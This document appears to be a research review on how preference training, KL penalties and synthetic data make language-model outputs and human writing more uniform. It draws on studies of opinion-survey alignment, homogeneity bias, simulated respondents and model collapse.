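One cause is a weak penalty for departing from the reference model, combined with unequal rewards. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at a penalty weight of β = 0.001 the higher-reward answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus with an equally small weight has the same effect.

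The other cause is that the reference model already favours the common answer, and equal rewards don't correct this. If a program gives every correct solution a reward of 1, the second term in the equation is zero for any two correct solutions, so their relative probabilities stay the same whatever the value of β. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 45% of the time and by a rare one 5% of the time, and fails otherwise. Ideal training removes the failures and leaves a 90/10 split between the methods, the same ratio as before.

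In this second case, training does not amplify common correct answers relative to rare ones. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every good answer to be likely, but someone who wants the model to keep its original proportions would call it a success. If the rewards also contain typicality bias, the common method scores slightly higher, so training amplifies it.

Between these two settings, a solution can contain several answers. Two answers end up equally likely when

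r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β(ln π_ref(y₁) − ln π_ref(y₂))

In one of their simulations, the answer that the reference model favoured had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two answers balance at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132. The simulated model favoured the first answer at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10. A single value of β usually can't balance many answers at once.

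They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward of 1 for either answer. In all but one of the runs with ordinary rewards, the model ended up giving a single answer. In most of these runs that answer was 1, which the model had favoured from the start. But the equation predicts that the model should keep its original ratio of 1s to 2s. The optimum is also the same for every run with the same β, so the equation can't explain why some runs settled on 2. Chance during training probably contributed, since a model that happens to sample mostly 2s gets most of its rewards for them.

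Changing the rewards solved much of the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues gave extra reward to correct answers that were unlikely under the reference model, just enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. Many runs then produced 1s and 2s in nearly equal numbers. For opinions, equal shares would over-represent minority views, but rewards can be designed for other shares. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a reward of β ln(target/reference) makes the KL solution equal to a chosen target. If the reference split between coffee and tea is 90/10 and the target is 70/30, this reward lowers coffee's share and triples tea's. However, the developer has to know the target shares in advance.

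### Would a different KL penalty help?

KL divergence is not symmetric, and some researchers attribute the bias to the direction that RLHF uses. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reverse KL, which averages over the model's own answers, lets the model concentrate on one good answer, while forward KL, which averages over the target's answers, forces it to cover all the good ones. The paper describes forward KL as the ideal solution but impossible to compute directly, so it uses an approximation within groups of sampled answers.

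GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition holds for models too simple to fit the target. A flexible model can match the target under either direction. If the target is 99.99% coffee, a model that matches it exactly still gives tea only 0.01%.

Using forward KL as the penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), is a different change, because it alters the target. According to *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), the best answer then gets a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever

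Δ/β ≥ (1 − a)/ε

where a is its probability under the reference model and Δ is its lead in reward over the next-best answer. If the reference is 70% coffee, a gap of 30β guarantees that coffee reaches 99%. With the usual penalty, 3.7β is enough. Forward KL therefore collapses much more slowly. In the coffee example with β = 0.1, it leaves tea with about 3%, compared with 0.01% under the usual penalty. This is still far below the 30% of raters who prefer tea.

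### Should output match the raters' shares?

Xiao's group proposes matching a model's answers to the proportions of raters who prefer them only on prompts without a single correct answer. If 20% of raters get a sum wrong, a model that matched them would also get it wrong 20% of the time.

Disagreement between raters can also be noise. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the dataset they used for their chat tests, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. In that case, giving the majority some extra weight helps cancel out individual mistakes. But a developer can't tell from the percentages alone whether a 63/37 split reflects carelessness or two groups with different values.

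Even a genuine preference doesn't determine how often the model should give each answer. If 70% of people prefer a short reply to a long one, those people don't necessarily want 30% of their replies to be long. The case for giving answers in proportion to their popularity is strongest when many people ask the same open question and no answer is better for everyone. But if someone has told the model that they dislike coffee, it should always suggest tea to them.

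### How close does real training get to the optimum?

The formulas describe the end point of perfect training for a model that can represent any distribution. Developers stop training much earlier, and a real model shares its parameters across millions of prompts, most of which no rater saw. The conference abstract of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes the path towards collapse, in which the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes linearly under idealised training.

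Suppose that 100 training steps double the odds of coffee, starting from 70/30 and without a penalty. Coffee's share is 82% after 100 steps, 90% after 200 and 99.96% after 1,000. If the odds shift at a speed proportional to the reward gap, doubling them takes about 21 times as long for a 51/49 preference as for a 70/30 one. Stopping early therefore protects the less popular answer more when preferences are nearly even than when there is a clear majority. It reduces the distortion, but training still pushes towards the majority answer.

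Experiments with real prompts show smaller losses of diversity than the formulas predict. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests with two standard reinforcement learning methods and tested it on creative questions. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, and 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other afterwards, differences well within the margin of error. Embedding diversity fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while the variety of word sequences rose. An earlier study cited by Skobelev and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety in instruction-following tasks.

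GX-Chen and colleagues write in the 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings "tend to" concentrate the target's probability on a single high-reward region, so the objective itself causes collapse whichever algorithm optimises it. This describes the optimum, and a model whose training stops before reaching it may keep much more of its variety. The theory correctly identifies a pressure towards the majority answer that neither more data nor a better reward model removes. It can't predict how far a particular model has moved, so developers have to measure how often the model gives each answer before and after preference training.

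## Whose opinions and values do models express?

Opinion surveys let researchers compare a model's answers with those of real populations, because thousands of people have already answered the same questions. These comparisons have shown that a model's average answer can be closer to the views of some groups than to those of others, and that a model can give one answer nearly every time to a question that divides people. Studies of stories and other free text have also found that models often portray members of marginalised groups as more alike than members of dominant ones.

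### How a survey test works

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They gave the questions to nine language models and recorded the probability of each answer letter, which shows the model's answer distribution without repeated sampling, and analysed refusals separately. They compared each model's distribution with that of the American public and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

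Most of the questions have ordered answers, so a near miss should count for less than an opposite answer. The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average number of steps by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. For questions with N options, the alignment between a model and a group is

A = average over questions of 1 − W/(N − 1)

Suppose 40% of a group like coffee a great deal, 30% a fair amount, 20% not much and 10% not at all. A model that always answers "a great deal" has a W of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1 and an alignment of 0.67. A model that always answers "a fair amount" has a W of 0.8 and a higher alignment of 0.73, although fewer people chose that answer. The score therefore tends to favour answers near the middle of the scale.

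### Which groups are closest?

In 2023, each of the 60 groups resembled the American public more than any of the nine models did. The base models were closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people than to conservative, poorer and less educated people. One of these, text-davinci-003, had an alignment of 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. OpenAI's base model davinci had an alignment of 0.77 with both, so the trained model was further from both groups.

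*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The Anthropic model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

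Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) provide the most detailed comparison for recent models in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 47 questions from the European Social Survey, repeating each question 20 times, and compared each model's most frequent answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. The table shows the average gap in alignment across the ten models.

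| Closer group | More distant group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable with their household income | People least comfortable with it | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

In this study, a one-step difference on a five-option question changes the score by 0.2, so the gap between Swedes and Bulgarians is a little less than half a step per question. Average alignment also varied between models, from 0.58 to 0.75. The gaps between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents to give every country a similar mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics.

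### Is there a Western, liberal tilt?

An opinion piece by a team led by Yalda Daryani, summarised in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, describes the models' typical outlook as "WHELM" (Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male). The European results support parts of this description. Alignment was higher for richer and more educated people, and higher for Scandinavia and central Europe than for some Balkan and Baltic countries. But nine of the ten models were closer to women's answers than to men's. Alignment was also above average for people living on farms or in the countryside and for those who spend little or no time online. The early OpenAI models were closest to conservatives on religion, so they were not consistently liberal either.

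A later study, also led by Daryani, has mixed results for the rest of the world. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models to estimate how people would answer ten World Values Survey questions. They placed the estimates for 40 countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasising economic and physical security to emphasising tolerance and self-expression. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of this map.

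When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's actual position. An answer at the centre of the map would have been closer. Naming the country reduced the average distance to between 0.15 units (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 0.24 units (Qwen3.6-Plus). The models therefore contained fairly accurate information that their default answers did not reflect, as in the earlier example of wedding customs.

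The remaining errors do not consistently lean Western. Qwen, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overestimated support for self-expression by 0.04 to 0.12 units, but Gemini did not. On the traditional–secular axis, Claude, GPT and Gemini made countries look slightly too traditional, by about 0.05 units, and only Qwen made them look too secular. The models were most accurate about Iran and least accurate about Thailand. They mostly preserved the differences between countries, although Claude noticeably understated them on the traditional–secular axis.

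Some errors came from outdated information. The survey round that best matched a model's portrayal of a country was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Since most countries became more secular over the period, this lag may explain why three models portrayed them as too traditional. It can't explain why models overstated support for self-expression, because that support was also rising.

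### One answer instead of a range

A model can be close to a group's average view and still misrepresent the group by leaving out disagreement within it. In the OpinionQA tests, text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, even on contentious topics. This helps explain why it was further from every political group than the base model. Durmus and colleagues found the same problem when they asked their model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

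Recent models vary widely in how consistently they answer the same question. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions it answered, GPT-5.5 on 54% and DeepSeek V4 on 15%. This consistency is a problem when researchers use a model's answers to represent a population. It is not a fault in itself, since a person asked the same question twice will often repeat the answer.

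In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer 20 OpinionQA questions as each of five imaginary respondents, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. For 57% of the 100 combinations of respondent and question, the model gave the same answer in all 50 attempts. Real people who fit the same description disagree with one another, so the answers should have varied more.

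Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found in *Aligned but Flattened* that training on survey data raised alignment scores but made six models' answers for people from different cultures much more alike, because the models moved towards the most common responses.

### Are some groups portrayed as more uniform?

Homogeneity bias occurs when a model's descriptions of one group are more alike than its descriptions of another. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) gives early examples from GPT-4, whose stories about Chinese people mentioned kung fu and whose descriptions of Latina women often used words such as "passionate" and "vibrant". Together, such descriptions reduce a group to a few traits, even if each one sounds positive.

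In *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) had six models write 30-word stories about Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They used the same 200 prompts for each group, such as a request for a story about someone facing a moral dilemma, and measured the cosine similarity between the stories. In five of the six models, stories about Black people were more alike than those about White people, and in five, stories about women were more alike than those about men. One small model showed the opposite pattern for race and another for gender. In all three GPT models, stories about White men were the most varied and stories about Black women the least.

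The effects were consistent but sometimes small, with estimates as low as 0.013 for race and 0.025 for gender among the models that showed the expected pattern. The study had no human-written stories for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the models exaggerate a habit of human writers or just reproduce it. Stories about Black women may also mention race and gender more often, which would raise their similarity even if the plots were equally varied.

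Lee and Jeon suspected that models are more certain of the next word when writing about marginalised groups. They measured the entropy of the models' word choices and found no difference between men and women in any model, and only inconsistent differences by race. This would explain why changing the temperature did not remove the bias in an earlier experiment they cite. They suggest the cause lies in the training data or in the models' internal representations, but they did not test either explanation.

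Other kinds of text show related patterns. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) asked models to describe themselves as members of different groups. The descriptions were less varied for non-binary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic people than for most other groups, and among the most varied for men. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), models wrote debates about sensitive topics, and the results showed what Dhingra calls stereotyping rather than erasure. In debates about terrorism, the models gave the stereotyped role to Arabs more than 80% of the time in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language. They almost never gave such a role to Western groups.

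### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o an instruction much like the coffee and tea example, telling it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A in all 200 attempts, though it correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to state the distribution. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

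A higher temperature can't correct this. In some of the tests, the scores of the two most likely answers differed by more than 14 before the software applied the temperature. At temperature T, a gap of 14 makes the leading answer e^(14/T) times as likely as the other. Even at T = 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows, the odds are about 1,100 to 1. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

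The researchers then compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five target distributions. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. If the target is 70% coffee, a model that always answers "coffee" has an error of 0.30.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
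| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In OLMo 2, the error grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. This agrees with the earlier evidence that several stages of training can reduce variety. But the paper's title overstates the problem by claiming that such models "cannot sample". The instruction-tuned Llama came within 0.02 of a 70/30 target, although it missed a 50/50 target by 0.41.

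Repeating a distribution stated in the prompt is also easy. A harder test asked GPT-4o to estimate how the American public had answered 100 OpinionQA questions. The error was 0.46 when the researchers combined its answers as 100 imaginary respondents, and 0.22 when they asked it once per question for the whole distribution. Matching the imaginary respondents' characteristics to those of the people polled did not reduce the error, so an unrepresentative selection was not the cause. But these polls are public and may have been in the training data, so the model may have recalled some results. The test therefore doesn't show how accurate its estimates would be for a new question.

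### Can models replace survey respondents?

Researchers and companies use language models as simulated respondents because they are cheaper and faster than interviews. They usually ask a model to play many different people, then count the answers as if they came from a sample of the population. If each simulated person always gives the same answer, asking again adds no information, and the total can be wrong however many answers are collected.

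Asking the model to describe the distribution is therefore the better way to estimate a population's answers. Similarly, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) found that models were usually better at predicting how someone from a country would answer than at playing that person. The study compared models' single answers to 101 questions with real survey results. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict the answer of someone from a named country reduced its average distance from that country's answers from 0.34 to 0.27, while asking it to play that person reduced the distance only to 0.31. The two methods worked equally well for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some distance was unavoidable, because a single answer can't match a divided population.

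Models also differ in the preferences they attribute to people. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models to estimate the probabilities that travellers with given characteristics would choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top choices were stable when the question was repeated, but this does not show that its estimates are accurate. Llama models of different sizes named the same five most likely airports in fewer than 13% of cases, and the answers varied more between these models than they did when one model was given different prompts.

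Some studies need individual respondents, for example to see whether people who hold one opinion also tend to hold another. Jang and colleagues reduced the error of simulated individuals from 0.46 to 0.36 by varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the description in the prompt. This also brought the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real gaps, so it added more than random noise.

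A model can match a population's average answer to every question and still get the combinations of answers wrong. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared the correlations between answers in four small models with those in real populations. With one method, Mistral 7B's average answers were about as close to Americans' as those of another Western country. But its answers to different questions were correlated much more strongly than people's are. Its correlations differed from the Americans' by 1.62, while those of any two human populations in the study differed by at most 0.95.

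Models asked to answer as a member of a group can also sound like outsiders imitating that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared free-text answers from four models with those of 3,200 people. Some people answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. When the models played non-binary people or people with impaired vision, their answers were often closer to the imitations than to what members of those groups said. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see crowds at the border. Some answers became more authentic when the prompt used names typical of a group instead of a label. The models tested were from 2023.

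A model may predict a person's answers better if it has more than demographic information about them. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gave models a respondent's answers to other questions and asked them to predict the answer to the next question. Instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models tended to be more accurate than their base versions, so instruction tuning doesn't make models worse at every kind of simulation. However, this method needs a real person to answer most of the questionnaire first.

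### How much do the results depend on the test?

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the views they measured this way also appear in ordinary conversation. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) also analyses free-text answers, because models may tend to agree with whatever statement they see.

Small changes to a test can alter its result. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports earlier findings that asking whether a model "disagrees or agrees", instead of "agrees or disagrees", can change its answer, and that base models are too sensitive to wording for surveys to measure their bias. The way software selects the answer also matters. When Libovický had Mistral 7B explain its reasoning before answering, its mean squared difference from Americans' average answers was 0.022 with random sampling and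 0.188 when the software always took the most likely token. The two countries furthest apart in the study, Germany and Iran, differed by 0.069. The same model can therefore look like a typical Western population or unlike any population studied.

Changing the language of a question has less effect than one might expect. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested still gave answers closer to those of Americans than of Russians when asked in Russian. In experiments by Wedgwood and colleagues, translating the questions without naming a country brought only one of four models closer to the people who speak the language. Language is also an imprecise stand-in for culture, since a question in Arabic could come from Egypt or Morocco. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which gave models a political test in 14 languages, warns that its design can't separate the effects of language and country,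 and that the test was made mainly for Western politics.

Refusals make the scores harder to interpret, although declining to take sides is not in itself a bias. In the European study, refusal rates ranged from 0.8% of attempts for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these concerned controversial topics or specific institutions, so the comparison may miss some of the questions on which groups differ most.

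Cautious answers can also lower or raise a model's alignment, depending on the answer options. Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Their model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, while about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose it. The model gave 67% to "depends on the situation" and wrote that it did not make moral judgements, so the low figure may reflect caution rather than a liberal tilt. On a scale with a midpoint, similar caution can raise alignment, as in the coffee example. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large often chose the midpoint, and they had the two highest alignments of the ten models.

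## Does homogeneity spread to people and to later models?

People who use a language model may adopt its ideas, phrases or opinions, and developers may train later models on text that earlier ones wrote. In experiments, AI suggestions make people's work somewhat more alike, at least while people are using the suggestions. Rare content can also disappear over generations of training, though much depends on whether developers keep the original human data. The evidence that these two processes reinforce each other and entrench people's values is much weaker.

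### Do people write more alike with AI?

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. Writers who scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most, while those who scored high gained little.

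The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher than among unaided stories when writers could get one idea from the model, and 0.72 points higher when they could get up to five. These differences are roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among unaided stories. The researchers compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by using the model but readers as a group get less variety.

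Later experiments mostly agree. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an increase of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If the measurements are normally distributed, a random measurement from the AI group would show more similarity than a random one from the unaided group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

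The size of the effect depends on the task. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) explains that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker for open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which only 6% of the toy ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those people produced alone.

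*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that variety across a population falls as more of its members work with the same AI agent. Offering agents that behave differently helped preserve variety.

### Does it matter how people use the model?

A model that supplies ideas affects variety differently from one that helps people develop their own. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) tested this on metaphors written by native and non-native English speakers. Without AI, the non-native speakers contributed more variety, especially when they thought of ideas in their first language. When a model supplied the ideas, everyone's metaphors became more alike and the non-native speakers' extra variety was no longer detectable. When the model only refined people's own ideas, both the overall variety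 and the non-native speakers' contribution to it remained.

An assistant can even increase the variety of people's ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more diverse after they refined them with a model that asked them questions. A model that made suggestions reduced diversity in one task, but not in a product design task where people first had to identify a need.

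Editing can still make the style of finished texts more uniform. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) examined over 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. In one part, they had three models polish or rephrase 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. They report that this reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

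This figure comes from the rewriting experiment, so it does not mean that published writing has lost that much variety. The result also depended on the instruction. When Llama 3 rephrased the stories, variance fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045. When it corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, though this increase was not significant in the main statistical test.

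Rewriting also made the authors harder to identify. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to infer traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten ones. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06. On the rewritten texts, the classifiers more often mistook Republicans for Democrats and more often judged authors to be older or male. The models therefore removed individual differences and also moved the texts towards the style of some groups.

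It is less clear whether such edits preserve what the writer meant. Sourati and colleagues think they mostly do, because 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, disagree. They gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, with human experts' feedback on each. The models' revisions changed the essays' embeddings more than the students' own revisions did, and moved them in a common direction, even when the models were told only to correct grammar.

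In one example, a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages. The grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready for the cars. Such a reversal changes few words, so embedding similarity may not reveal it.

People don't always undo such changes. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) asked people to edit AI-written text to match their own style, and they often left in words typical of AI. They may not have recognised these words as such, or may have felt that the words suited them.

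### Whose style do people move towards?

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested whether AI suggestions favour one culture. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, a festival or holiday, and a public figure, and to write an email asking for leave. About half the participants in each country saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model often suggested pizza and sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the festival.

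The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. To find out which group's writing had changed more, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's AI-assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones. The suggestions moved Indian essays towards American ones (0.22 standard deviations) more than they moved American essays towards Indian ones (0.12). Indians also accepted more of the suggestions, 25% compared with 19%, but had to modify them in more of their tasks.

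Some of the change was in content. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI often described worship and religious meaning, while those with AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Style also changed. A classifier trained on the leave requests, which gave little reason to mention cultural details, identified the writer's country for 83% of requests written without AI and 60% of those written with it. The vocabulary of the Indian essays became more varied with AI and reached the American level, so individual texts can become richer while the difference between two groups disappears.

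These results describe the finished essays, and AI had supplied about half of the text in the Indian essays and 42% in the American ones. Part of the similarity may therefore be between passages the model wrote. The significance tests also overstate the certainty, because they treat every pair of essays as independent even though each essay appears in dozens of pairs. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that embedding similarity partly reflects text length, but this is a smaller concern here because the essays in all four groups were of similar length.

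### Has published writing become more uniform?

Experiments can isolate the effect of AI but last minutes or hours, so longer-term evidence comes from trends in published writing, where other things besides AI also change. Sourati and colleagues followed Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts from 2018 onward, and found that the variance in writing complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

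The timing fits an effect of AI better in some cases than in others. Variance among the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT's release, though it fell faster afterwards. Variance among the news articles dropped abruptly at the release, before many journalists could have changed how they worked, and the amount of AI-written text did not significantly predict later variance. It did predict later variance among the abstracts, with a delay of up to five months, and among the Reddit stories, with a delay of up to 20 months. But a test that uses 20 past months to predict each value in a series of only 83 is fragile, and successful prediction doesn't show that AI text caused the change.

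*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting convergence in the writing of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at a large conference on human–computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence rhythm did not become more uniform. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but by 2026 the overlap had returned to its historical level. The use of words typical of AI peaked around 2024.

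Writers may have started to avoid sounding like a model. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) measured how closely people's writing resembled AI-era language. The resemblance grew in early 2023, by 23% in social media posts and 15% in formal writing, then declined from late 2023. The paper attributes the decline to the stigma of sounding like AI. This is plausible, but the models were also changing then, and the text does not show writers' motives.

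As with the models' own answers, form and content can follow different trends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined programs that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science website. After AI assistants spread, the code's syntax became more uniform, but embeddings showed no comparable loss of variety in meaning. The code converged mostly in mundane parts that a programmer probably wouldn't specify when asking for a solution.

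### Do people pick up words from chatbots?

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied unscripted speech because a writer can paste an AI's words without learning them. They searched 824,634 podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT adds when it edits human text, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast". To estimate how popular each word would have been without ChatGPT, they combined usage data for other words whose popularity had previously followed the same trend.

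In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The increase was only 9% in a general sample, and use in sports podcasts fell slightly. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common and eight became less common, but the evidence was clear for only 13 of the increases and two of the decreases.

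The rise of "delve" had reversed by the end of the study, when the word was 15% less common than expected in science and technology podcasts. By then, newer models had replaced GPT-3.5 and many people recognised the word as a sign of AI. Other words, including "meticulous" and "boast", remained more common than expected.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for an object, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each person. After the game and a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

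Random assignment makes this good evidence that a chatbot can change the words people choose, at least for a few minutes. People also pick up words from each other in conversation, so the result doesn't show that chatbots have an unusually strong influence. Chatbots differ from people in that one model can talk to millions of people.

### What happens when models learn from models?

Developers collect training data from the web, where AI-written text is now common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of web pages contained some by August 2026, with a higher share in English than in other languages. AI-written text was least common on the pages most central to the web's network of links.

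Model collapse, the loss of rare content over generations of training on such text, can happen by chance alone. Suppose that 1% of people hold a certain view and a model learns from a random sample of 100 of their answers. The probability that the view is missing from the sample is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the next model learns only from 100 answers by the first, a view missing from those answers can't return. The probability that the view has disappeared rises to 53% after two generations and to over 80% after ten. Its average share over many repetitions of the process stays at 1%, so copying isn't biased against it. The view disappears in most repetitions and becomes more common in a few.

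Larger samples make this kind of loss less likely. With 1,000 answers instead of 100, the view is missing from the first sample only about 0.004% of the time. Real training sets contain billions of documents, so chance alone would not remove a view held by 1% of people, but it could remove a custom described on three web pages.

A larger sample does not help if each model also amplifies the majority. If every generation squares the odds of coffee over tea, as preference training can, tea's share falls from 30% to 16%, then 3%, then 0.1% over three generations.

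*Context Collapse* (2026) follows Shumailov and colleagues in describing two stages of decline. In early collapse, models lose rare content while common content still looks normal, so average quality is a poor warning sign. In late collapse, the output narrows until it no longer resembles the original data.

### Does keeping human data prevent collapse?

The calculation above assumes that each generation's data replace the previous data. If developers instead add model-written text to the human text they already have, every view in the original sample stays available. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, compare the two cases for a model that learns a normal distribution from n examples per generation. With replacement, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. With accumulation, the expected share of the original variance that survives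 is

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

This is 84% for n = 10 and 98% for n = 100, even after infinitely many generations.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves a similar result for linear models, where the error stays below a fixed limit if new data are added to the old and grows without limit if new data replace the old. Accumulating model-written text without keeping the human data slows the growth of the error but does not stop it. *Position* (2025) adds that the human share of an accumulating collection approaches zero, so avoiding collapse does not require that share to stay fixed.

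*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that mixing real and synthetic data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Suppose half of a training set comes from people, who answer coffee 70% of the time, and half from a model that answers coffee 90% of the time. A new model trained on this set will learn to answer coffee 80% of the time. This 10-point error is limited, so it is not collapse as *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines it. But more data with the same mix will never correct the error, and *Strong Model Collapse* counts that as collapse.

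Model-generated text on the web seems to add to human text more than it replaces it, because old human text remains available and developers can keep their earlier collections. Total collapse therefore seems unlikely. A lasting bias towards whatever models over-produce is more likely, especially on recent topics with little older human text.
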